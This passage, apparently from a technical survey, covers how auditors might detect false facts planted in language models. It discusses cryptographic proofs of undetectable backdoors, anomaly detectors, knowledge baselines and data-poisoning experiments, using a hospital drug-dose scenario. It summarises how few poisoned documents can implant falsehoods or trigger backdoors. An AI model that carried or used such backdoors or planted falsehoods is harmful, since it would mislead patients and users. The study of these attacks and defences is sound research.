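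The tennis ball example also has a parallel in language models. The hospital's model gives the dose of Corden as 15 mg instead of 10 mg because it was trained on web pages containing that careless error. Anyone who would benefit from the error can exploit it without altering the model.

### Facts that no pattern reveals

Obscure facts make up a large part of some kinds of text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts from arbitrary ones. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because a model can learn the rule from other examples. A claim that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary. If the training data does not mention her lunch, the rest of the data cannot show whether the claim is true.

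They estimate how many such facts a model has missed from the share that it saw exactly once:

$$\widehat{MF} = \frac{\text{number of facts that appear exactly once}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents, each assumed to state at most one fact of this kind. Suppose ten documents report lunches. Three report the same lunch, two report another, and the remaining five each report one that appears nowhere else. Then $\widehat{MF} = 5/10 = 0.5$. By a statistical result known as the Good–Turing estimate, about half of any further documents would report a lunch that is not yet in the data. (With only ten documents this is very rough, but the error shrinks as $n$ grows.)

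This matters for a model that is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match the frequencies in the language it learned from. If half of new lunch reports would be unfamiliar, a calibrated model must give about half its probability to unfamiliar lunches. It can't tell which of those happened, and nearly all conceivable lunches did not. Much of what it generates will therefore be false. Under their simplest assumptions, Kalai and Vempala prove that with at least 99% probability

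$$\text{hallucination rate} \geq \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose a model is trained on a million documents, and half of them each report a lunch that appears in no other document. If the model's miscalibration is 0.05 and there are a million false lunches for every true one, the lower bound on the fraction of its reported lunches that are invented is 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 44%, even though every training document was true.

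Kalai and Vempala's result covers only text that a model generates without a prompt, and they find no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear many times in its training data. They also stress that hallucination is not inevitable, because further training after pre-training can reduce it, though with some loss of calibration. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes an intervention that deliberately reduces calibration to reduce hallucination, by concentrating probability on well-learned facts. This would presumably not remove a planted claim, because an attacker can repeat the claim until the model learns it well.

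The result is partly reassuring for an investigator. When a model makes up an answer because the right one was missing from its training data, nothing in that data favours one made-up answer over another. The hospital's model, for example, gives a different dose for the drug Delvan each time it is asked. A planted fact comes out the same each time. The errors that most resemble planted facts are those a model copied from false text, which Kalai and Vempala exclude by assuming perfect training data. If the false claim is also arbitrary, the rest of the corpus contains no evidence that the text was false.

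### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The arguments so far leave open whether a more skilled investigator, or one with full access to the weights, could find the planted content. Cryptographers have proved that, in some settings, no such investigator could detect a backdoor in any feasible amount of computing time.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company, as the adversary, delivers a model that performs well in every test, but keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by making tiny changes to the application. The bank, as the detector, may run any test whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A backdoor is undetectable if no such test can tell the delivered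 model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extend the result to companies that scramble their networks before release, for instance to protect trade secrets. The theorems differ in what the bank can see and in what they assume:

| Theorem | Training method | What the detector sees | Assumption |
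|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first | Any | Only the model's answers | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second | Random Fourier features, a method for networks with one hidden layer | All weights and the training data | Certain problems about lattices are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any, followed by scrambling | The complete scrambled network | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

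A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that, if two programs have the same size and behaviour, no efficient test can distinguish their scrambled versions. Cryptographers have good candidates for both, but nobody has proved that either exists. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

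In the second theorem, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A bank could verify the code and every training example and still receive a backdoored model. Establishing what authorised training would have produced therefore also requires checking the source of randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues think attacks that only poison the data would probably be detectable by someone with the weights, because statistical tests already catch many of them.

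These results don't cover a false fact that appears without a trigger. The first theorem guarantees that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. If the hospital's model gives 50 mg for Arvol to everyone who asks, the ordinary question is such an input. The definition requires the backdoor to defeat every efficient test, including asking about Arvol, even if the bank or hospital might never think to ask. Kalavasis and colleagues' definition for language models likewise requires the model to behave like the honest one unless a hidden signal in the prompt activates the backdoor. They assume a method of hiding such signals in text but do not build one. A planted dose that appears only after a secret signal would fall within that definition.

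Indistinguishability obfuscation can hide whether a model's answer was planted. Suppose two equally large models give identical answers to every possible prompt, including 50 mg for Arvol, but that answer came from a typing error in one and sabotage in the other. If their owners obfuscate both models this way, no efficient test of the weights can determine which is which. This follows directly from the definition of such obfuscation, but the guarantee applies only to models that give the same answer to every prompt.

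### When a defender can win

Proofs of undetectability describe the best possible attacker. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) looks for conditions under which a defender can still win. The defender has an advantage the bank lacked, because she sees a particular input and has to decide whether the model is misbehaving on it. A pharmacist who already suspects the dose of Arvol is in a similar position.

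They set the problem up as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker picks an honest function $f$ from some class $\mathcal{F}$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker picks a tampered function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to $f$ on $x^*$ and may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
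4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each half the time, and has to decide which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". With the constants in the proof, the defender has at least a 99.8% chance of winning when the class has VC dimension 100 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million.

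The defender wins by using the model's other answers. She samples its behaviour on random inputs, learns a function that fits the sample, and uses that function to predict the answer to the suspect input. She repeats this many times, takes the majority prediction, and raises the alarm if the model's answer differs from it. This resembles the consistency check, in which replies about Arvol's tablet counts can reveal a false dose.

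The strategy fails when the facts are arbitrary. Suppose the honest answers to eight yes-or-no questions about people's lunches are as unrelated as eight coin tosses, and the attacker reverses one of them, so $\varepsilon = 1/8$. All 256 combinations of answers are equally likely both before and after the change, whichever question the defender is asked to judge, so she wins exactly half the time, however much computing power she has. Christiano and colleagues prove their limit with essentially this construction. Applying it to facts is an inference, but a close one, because a model that has memorised many unrelated facts can likewise give any combination of answers. To do better, the defender needs evidence the game does not give her, such as Alexa Wilkins's receipt.

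The guarantee also requires the trigger to be chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues show why using functions that return yes for one input and no for all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could start with a function that returns yes only on the trigger, then change it to return yes only on some other input. Both functions would look like ordinary members of the class, so the defender could do no better than guess. Real attackers choose which fact to plant and can pick one that is easy to hide.

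Limited computing time makes the defender's task harder. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, the defender has an efficient strategy for that class. She has no such strategy for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are general enough to imitate neural networks, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled circuits, although trained networks may be hard to read in a looser sense. They also note that the defender could easily find the trigger if she had the secret key used to construct the circuit. By analogy, access to the whole training process might make detection feasible when access to the finished model alone does not.

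Christiano and colleagues found a much faster defence for one class of models, decision trees. A decision tree runs a series of tests on the input, each chosen by the result of the last, until it reaches an output. If all inputs are equally likely, an output that takes unusually many tests is suspicious, because a tampered tree needs a long path to single out one rare input. The defender only has to count the tests run on this input and can ignore the rest of the tree. They call defences that look at how a model reached its output mechanistic, and regret that there are so few examples.

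### Looking for unusual internal reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to neural networks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) defines the problem in terms of a defender who has the model's weights and a trusted set of examples on which the model is known to behave normally. The defender knows nothing about how the model was trained. For each new input, she has to decide whether the output came from the same internal mechanisms as the outputs on the trusted set. The paper proposes comparing examples with influence functions, which estimate how far two examples depend on the same weights.

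A simpler way is to compare activations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes a detector that summarises each example as a list of numbers $x$ taken from the model's layers. From the trusted examples it computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$, which records how the numbers vary together, and scores a new example by its Mahalanobis distance:

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

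This is the distance from the trusted average, adjusted so that a deviation counts for more in directions where trusted examples hardly vary.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, ran the most detailed of these tests. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer as well as they could if the prompt mentioned Alice or one of fifteen similar characters, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb if it mentioned Bob or one of his fifteen counterparts. Question topics included capital cities, city populations, school science and arithmetic. The trusted set had only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The detectors had to separate Alice-like from Bob-like prompts on hard questions with names that were not in the trusted set.

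The best detector reached a mean AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, which means that on Llama it ranked about one in five pairs of a normal and an anomalous example in the wrong order. It had the advantage of using the unlabelled test examples as well as the trusted ones. Detectors that had to catch an anomaly at its first appearance did modestly worse. On Llama, the average scores for every subject other than arithmetic were below 0.8, and many were close to chance. These included city populations, even though Llama had learned to treat the two groups of names differently on that subject, so there was a difference to detect.

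On questions where Alice's and Bob's answers agreed, the best detector still scored 0.926 on Mistral and 0.806 on Llama, which supports the idea that the detectors respond to more than a wrong answer. Part of that performance may come from the names. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the single pair of names with thirty-two, detection on Mistral got harder or stayed the same for all but one subject, which suggests that earlier detectors had partly been recognising "Alice". Combining several detectors would not obviously help, because the subjects that were hard for one tended to be hard for the others.

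Johnston and colleagues conclude that the technique may suit low-stakes uses but must improve before anyone relies on it for higher-stakes ones. It is probably even less suited to detecting planted facts that have no trigger. Their models had two ways of answering the same question, and a name switched between them. But a model that learned a false dose from ordinary-looking documents may retrieve it exactly as it retrieves a true one, so there would be no unusual mechanism to detect. Direct changes to the weights are a better target for detection, and researchers have built classifiers for facts altered that way.

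A broad trusted set is also hard to build. The pharmacist could assemble one from doses she has checked, but a drug unlike any of those might look anomalous only because it is unfamiliar. To cover more of the model's answers, she would need to know which of them are normal, and that requires a survey of what an unaltered model knows and gets wrong.

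## How much of an unaltered model's knowledge can be measured

To recognise a changed answer, an investigator needs a baseline record of how the unaltered model answers. Researchers have built such records either by asking a model prepared questions or by having it list facts and then asking about whatever it mentions.

### Prepared questions

The first well-known question set was LAMA, from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). Each question is a fact from an existing collection, written as a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of France is ___". A model scores better the higher it ranks the true word within a fixed vocabulary. A model that fails on one wording might succeed on another, so *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) treats the LAMA score as only a lower bound on what a model knows.

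LAMA has about 50,000 facts. Newer question sets are smaller and harder. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) has 1,000 questions, and *AA-Omniscience* (2025) has 6,000 from six fields, including law and health. One AA-Omniscience question, given as an example in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), is about the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a certain phrase. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. GPT-5 answered 81% of the remaining questions wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know, so it was wrong on about half of all the questions (0.61 × 0.81 ≈ 0.49). Newer models may do better, but with error rates like these, a wrong answer to an obscure question is weak evidence of tampering.

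A wrong answer can mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact and failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated these cases for 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each, and collected eight responses to every question. The grade of a question $q$ is

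$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ and $i_q$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect responses. Two of the ten questions supply the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer would come. If the grade exceeds 0.5 on either of them, the model counts as having encoded the fact. To count as knowing it, the model must exceed 0.5 on all four of the plain questions. Two of these follow the order of the source text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reverse it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

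The strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately, and 11% to 12% even when they could reason first. Because reasoning changes which facts a model appears to have, a baseline is comparable only with later tests that use the same reasoning setting. The facts came from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in training data, so the 95% figure may not hold for material such as a hospital's dosing guidance.

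### Extracting a knowledge base from a model

A prepared set covers only what its makers thought to ask. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, had the model supply the topics instead:

1. Ask the model for everything it knows about one starting subject, as triples. They chose the engineer Vannevar Bush.
2. Have the model pick out the named entities among the objects of those triples, such as MIT.
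3. Ask for triples about each of these, and repeat.
4. Merge duplicates, such as the relations "isA" and "instanceOf".

They ran this on GPT-4o-mini and stopped after ten rounds, which took 27 hours and cost $3,500 including trial runs. The resulting knowledge base, GPTKB, holds 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities, roughly 2,000 times as many facts as LAMA.

Nobody could check that many triples by hand, so Hu and colleagues had a second language model compare a sample of 1,000 with web search results. It rated 31% as true, 61% as plausible, 1% as implausible and 7% as false, so the search results neither confirmed nor refuted most of them. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examined a later version with 100 million triples, extracted from GPT-4.1 for over $14,000. A similar check of that version rated 75% as true and 5.5%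 as plausible. GPT-4.1 scores 90.2% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so such tests can overstate how accurate the rest of a model's knowledge is.

The newest version has 38.4 million triples, and Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*, report that human checkers found 94.5% of a sample of 200 to be true. The rise from 31% doesn't measure how much models have improved, because the extraction method and the checks changed as well. For example, an automatic judge rated 92.8% of GPTKB 2.0's triples as true when it could read a description of the subject, and 80% when it could not. ("Munich" is both a city and a film.)

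The errors in the GPT-4.1 knowledge base closely resemble planted facts. Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 triples that they could not verify, and 32 of them had the wrong object, usually one related to the correct object. One triple listed William McKinley, who died in 1901, as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. An attacker who makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also changes only the object. Of the seven domains Ghosh and colleagues compared, politics had the largest share of false triples, at 27.3%, against 17.5% for locations. Politics is also an obvious target for propagandists, and an investigator would have the highest rate of unplanted errors to rule out there.

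Consistency checks would also raise many false alarms on this model. Marriage is symmetric, but only 16% of the marriages in the knowledge base appeared in both directions. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for the missing direction of 100 marriages, it named the right spouse in 9% of cases, gave no answer in 13%, and made up an answer in the rest.

An extracted knowledge base is also incomplete. Hu and colleagues regard theirs as a lower bound, since other prompts might bring out more. It also includes triples that the model doesn't reliably produce, which would not count as facts in the sense used here. When they repeated the request about Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 runs returned about 21 triples each. Those runs contained 79 different triples in total, and the average triple appeared in only 14 of them, although some of the variation was just wording.

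Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested this instability on small topics such as ancient Babylon. They ran the extraction ten times on GPT-4.1-mini with the same settings. On average, 58% of the entities from one run had a close match in another, rising to 72% for the most popular entities. When they kept only the entities common to three runs, agreement between such sets rose to 75%, so an auditor can get a more stable set by discarding entities that appear in only one run. Some models did not stop on their own. GPT-4.1-mini did, after about 11,700 triples on Babylon, but Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million, mostly invented, when Giordano and Razniewski halted it after 96 hours. The two big GPTKB extractions, from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, also had not finished on their own, so the number of facts those models contain is unknown.

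### Answers that change with the wording or the language

Even if a fact is on the list, the model may answer differently next time. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, with randomness in their answers turned off. In the worst cases, rephrasing a question without changing its meaning changed whether the answer was correct for 23% of questions, and 47% of the sets of paraphrases got conflicting answers. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that, averaged across models, 15% to 30% of questions got two or more distinct answers, depending on the benchmark.

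A rewording can change many individual answers without changing overall performance if it makes some questions harder and others easier. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect of phrasing, but they compared overall performance under two styles of wording, so their tests could miss such changes. A pharmacist monitoring a model's answers about one drug needs to know about individual answers. She could ask the model several paraphrases of a question, repeat each one, and record the whole spread of answers as the baseline.

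Language has a larger effect. In *PolyFact* (2026), von Rad, Arts and colleagues built a set of 60,000 facts in 12 languages to study how models trained mainly on English fail to give facts in other languages even when they can give them in English. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled answers from four open models many times per question and found their behaviour across languages "systematically unstable". The problem persists in bigger models. According to *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), the inconsistency has moved to harder tasks as models improved, and it is more common for rarer information. In Giordano and Razniewski's Babylon runs, changing the language of the prompts cut the share of matching entities from 58% to 22%, though some of that drop may come from difficulty matching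 names across languages.

A model's baseline in English is therefore a poor guide to its answers in Bulgarian. If a model gives the right drug dose in English and a wrong one in Bulgarian, an attack on Bulgarian text could be the cause, but unaltered models show the same pattern.

### Knowledge that a model rarely states

Some facts are in the weights but almost never come out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how many by defining knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$ to a question $q$, and let $S$ be any method of using the model to score answers. Then

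$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big]$$

is the share of pairs in the right order. The score $S$ can be external, using only the probabilities of the model's output, or internal, using its activations. If an internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external one, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would write each one put BMW first and ordered three of the eight pairs correctly, so $K = 0.375$. A probe on the model's activations ordered all eight correctly, so $K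 = 1$.

The full experiment used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers, had a language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe, trained on separate questions, measured more knowledge than any external score in all twelve combinations of model and topic. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it in 1,000 samples.

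These models are small, and the experiment used only one wording of each question, so the gap could be quite different with larger models or other wordings. Still, the result makes it harder to interpret changes in a model's answers over time. Suppose Gemma never answered "Volvo Buses" before finetuning and always does afterwards. The finetuning may have added the fact, or it may only have made a fact the model already stored easier to retrieve. It could also do this to a falsehood that the model learned in pre-training and seldom stated.

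### Errors about rare things

*PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models generally invent more about rare subjects, and reports that they treat concepts that don't exist much as they treat rare ones. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that much of the difficulty with rare subjects comes from failing to retrieve facts the model has encoded. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning first, it could recall 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited.

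Two measurements don't show accuracy falling as facts become rarer. Ghosh and colleagues found that the accuracy of GPT-4.1's triples held steady as the extraction moved further from its starting point, even though fewer of the entities had Wikidata entries. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) measured how often models invent codes for medical concepts, and found almost no correlation with how often a concept occurs in hospital discharge summaries (−0.04). The codes are arbitrary numbers, though, and the code for a common concept may appear on few web pages, so discharge summaries may be a poor measure of what is rare in the training data.

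If the usual pattern holds, an unaltered model's answers about an obscure drug such as Arvol are already among its least reliable, even before an attacker plants a false fact about the drug.

### Searching a hundred million facts

Two calculations illustrate what this means for a search of the whole model. Their numbers are invented, except for the total of 100 million facts, which is about the size of the first two GPTKB versions.

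In the first, an attacker has altered one fact of the 100 million, and an auditor tests 100,000 chosen at random. The chance that the altered fact is among them is

$$\frac{100{,}000}{100{,}000{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

To have an even chance of testing a single altered fact, the auditor would have to test 50 million facts. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of fully profiling a frontier model on their 2,150 facts at about $500. At that rate, profiling it on 100 million facts would cost about $23 million. The GPT-4.1 extraction cost far less because it gathered many triples with each request and did not check whether most of them were true. Random testing works better against widespread tampering. If the attacker had altered 1,000 unrelated facts, the chance of testing at least one would be $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, although the auditor would still have to recognise it.

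In the second calculation, the auditor has an automatic detector and runs it on everything. The attacker has altered 1,000 of the 100 million facts. The detector flags 90% of altered facts and, by mistake, 1% of unaltered ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Unaltered | 999,990 | 98,999,010 | 99,999,000 |

With about 900 true flags and a million false ones, fewer than one in a thousand flagged facts has been altered. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%.

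A rate of 1% is optimistic for many simple tests. A detector that flagged every false statement in the GPT-4.1 knowledge base would flag nearly 20 million, according to Ghosh and colleagues' figures. Comparing the model with an earlier version removes the old errors but adds false alarms, because clean training also changes some answers. A second detector with the same accuracy and entirely independent mistakes would reduce the flags to 810 true and about 10,000 false, but real detectors are unlikely to be so independent.

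### Choosing a list of facts to protect

False alarms are much easier to check when the list of facts is short. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a list of 1,000 facts produces about ten, and if the facts are drug doses, a pharmacist can look up all ten. A measured baseline is therefore most useful for testing each new version of the model against such a list.

Factual benchmarks offer some guidance on which facts to list. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) selects questions that interest many users, have answers in Wikipedia, and either never go out of date or name the date they apply to. It then keeps only the questions that models find difficult. An auditor should instead prefer facts that the unaltered model gets right every time, in every wording and language that matters to her, so that a wrong answer stands out. By Calderon and colleagues' measure, about a third of even well-documented facts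 could fail that requirement. If such a fact is too important to leave out, the hospital could have the model look it up rather than answer from memory.

Popularity alone would be a poor criterion for choosing facts, since few people ask about Arvol. The auditor also has to consider how much harm a wrong answer would do and who would gain from it. Good candidates are drug doses, voting dates and the safety records of products whose makers have rivals. For each listed fact, she can add a few related questions to check that the model's answers are consistent.

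An attacker can still choose a fact outside the list. Keeping the list secret and changing it both help. If the hospital has 50,000 facts worth protecting and tests a different 1,000 each month, it has a 24% chance of testing an altered fact within a year. A list can also limit the damage by leaving open to attack only facts whose alteration would do less harm, but that depends on the auditor and the attacker agreeing about which facts matter. A company that wants a model to misstate a small competitor's safety record may care about a single fact that no auditor would think to include.

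Random tests of the unlisted facts cannot certify them either, because the attacker needs to alter only one fact to give a patient ten times the right dose of Arvol. If the auditor draws 100,000 of the 100 million facts at random and finds no alterations, she can be 95% confident only that the attacker altered fewer than about 3,000 facts, even if she can recognise every alteration.

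## Experiments that train models on false documents

Researchers who train a model on false documents know which fact they altered, unlike an auditor who has to search the whole model for it. They can therefore measure how much false text it takes to change an answer, and what else in the model changes with it.

### Watching answers flip

Churina and colleagues chose 52 well-established facts and paired each with a plausible false alternative, such as the tiger being the fastest animal instead of the cheetah. They prepared passages in five styles, from forum posts to academic prose, that gave either the true or the false answer. They then continued pre-training four sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model family, on these passages alone. The largest model had 7 billion parameters. The poison ratio is the share of passages that give the false answer.

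At a ratio of 10%, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% at a ratio of 50%, and to more than 55% at ratios of 90% and 100%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The detailed results for the 50% ratio contradict the paper's abstract, which gives "over 55%" for all ratios from 50% up. At every ratio, roughly a quarter to a third of answers were neither the correct answer nor the false one. The false answers mostly replaced correct ones, and the models did not become vaguer.

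Churina and colleagues saved copies of the models, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A model's preference between two answers usually stayed much the same over many checkpoints and then switched quickly. When all the passages were false, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps. They reported this as about 100,000 tokens, although the batch size in their appendix allows up to ten times as many. A developer who tests a model halfway through an update could therefore find no problem shortly before an answer changes.

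They used the logit lens to find where in the network the false answer took over. This method applies the model's final step to the hidden state at a middle layer, which gives the answer the model would favour if it stopped there. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the false answers mostly overtook the true ones between layers 25 and 36. When all the training data was false, the correct answer trailed at the last layer by an average of about 7.3 on the model's logarithmic scale, a gap that makes the false answer roughly 1,500 times as likely. With 50% false data the correct answer trailed by 1.5, and with 10% it still led by 3 to 4. The layer where the false answer took over varied a lot between facts. It was layer 9 for a question about the zebra and the okapi, while "cheetah" stayed ahead until layer 26.

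Copying a clean model's hidden state into the poisoned model at a late layer restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases. This worked less well when the poisoned model preferred the falsehood more strongly. The results suggest that late layers play a large part in expressing the planted answer. They do not yet provide a test for whether an answer was planted, because a legitimate correction, such as Besten's new dose, also replaces one stored answer with another and might produce the same pattern.

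Poisoning affected more than the 52 facts. Scores on HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, fell sharply in every poisoned condition and much less in control models trained on unpoisoned text. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that poisoning left overall performance intact. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness were mostly stable. When Churina and colleagues asked the models to justify their false answers, early checkpoints gave coherent explanations, for example that helium has four protons. Later checkpoints kept the false answers, but their explanations broke down into repetition. In Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but they more often gave neither the correct answer nor the planted one.

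The extra training for these models consisted entirely of restatements of 52 facts. No real update looks like that, so the experiment is better evidence of how answers flip than of how much false text an attacker would need.

### How much false text is enough

Zhang and colleagues, whose model answered that Texas is smaller than California, poisoned a much smaller share of the data, 0.1% of the pre-training set. The effect carried over to questions outside the poisoned data and could persist through the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. One of their 7-billion-parameter models recommended HP printers over Epson printers for high-volume printing, as they had intended. Such a planted preference is even harder to fact-check than a false dose, because you can't look up which brand is better in a reference work.

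*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in Nature Medicine, describes an experiment that inserted medical misinformation into The Pile, a large public training corpus. According to NYU Langone, one of the institutions involved, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. The poisoned models still matched clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a hospital choosing a model by those scores would not have detected the poisoning.

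The smallest share of poisoned documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In its largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch and found that 100 documents were not enough.

The poisoned documents in Anthropic's study taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and none of them planted a false fact. The researchers measured success by how much less predictable the text became when the trigger was present. In smaller experiments, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, or comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* describes the gibberish correctly,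 but the figure of 250 in its title is easy to quote out of context.

| Study | What the researchers planted | Share of the training text |
|---|---|---|
| Churina and colleagues | False answers to 52 questions | 10–100% of passages in continual pre-training |
| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals | False capitals for 11 countries | About 35% of tokens in continual pre-training |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfires | A false claim about arson arrests | 1.76% of tokens in continual pre-training |
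| Zhang and colleagues | False or slanted comparisons | 0.1% of pre-training data |
| *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* | Medical misinformation | 0.001% of training data |
| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.00016% of pre-training tokens (13-billion-parameter model) |

The studies measured success differently and trained very different models, so their percentages do not rank the attacks by ease. The percentages also do not account for how much true text competed with the falsehood. In Tian and Rizoiu's main experiments on small Qwen2.5 models, the training data kept 465 true statements about the capital of each targeted country. Adding 500 false statements per country led the models to favour the false capital in 54.5% of cases, and adding 1,000 did so in every case. In separate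 runs on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, where the new training text contained no true statements about the targets, 128 presentations of each false statement were enough to flip all twelve planted facts in both models.

The two sets of runs also differed in model size and training settings, so they don't isolate the effect of competing text. Still, the results fit the expectation that an obscure fact is easier to change than a famous one. If so, drugs are a worrying target, because the names of specific medications are among the rarest medical terms in The Pile, according to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*.

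Further training does not reliably remove a planted fact. When Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned Qwen models on more text that left out the targeted countries, the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. The German-switching backdoor, by contrast, slowly weakened under clean training.

### Following a planted fact into a decision

Most of these experiments count an attack as successful if the model gives the false answer when asked. Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether the falsehood affects decisions that depend on the fact. For the most detailed comparisons, they trained three models from the same starting point:

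- Clean model A read extra statements that named the true capitals.
- Poisoned model P read the same rows in the same order with the same random seed, except that the target statements named false capitals.
- Clean model B read the same text as A with a different random seed.

Model A is the matched control, and model B shows how much two honestly trained models differ by chance.

The decisions come from a game called *Guess the Capital*, which never appears in the training data. A board shows eight city cards. For France, they might be Paris, the planted false answer, Berlin, and six others. The model doesn't see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed program picks the card that best fits the answers. Any two cards imply different answers to exactly four of the questions, so one wrong answer cannot change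 the result. Berlin beats Paris only if the model's answers fit Berlin on at least three of those four questions, or on two if the tie-break favours Berlin.

Let $T(X,Y)$ be the share of boards on which model $X$ leads to the true card and model $Y$ leads to the planted one. The poisoned model's excess is

$$T_{\text{excess}} = T(A,P) - \tfrac{1}{2}\{T(A,B) + T(B,A)\}$$

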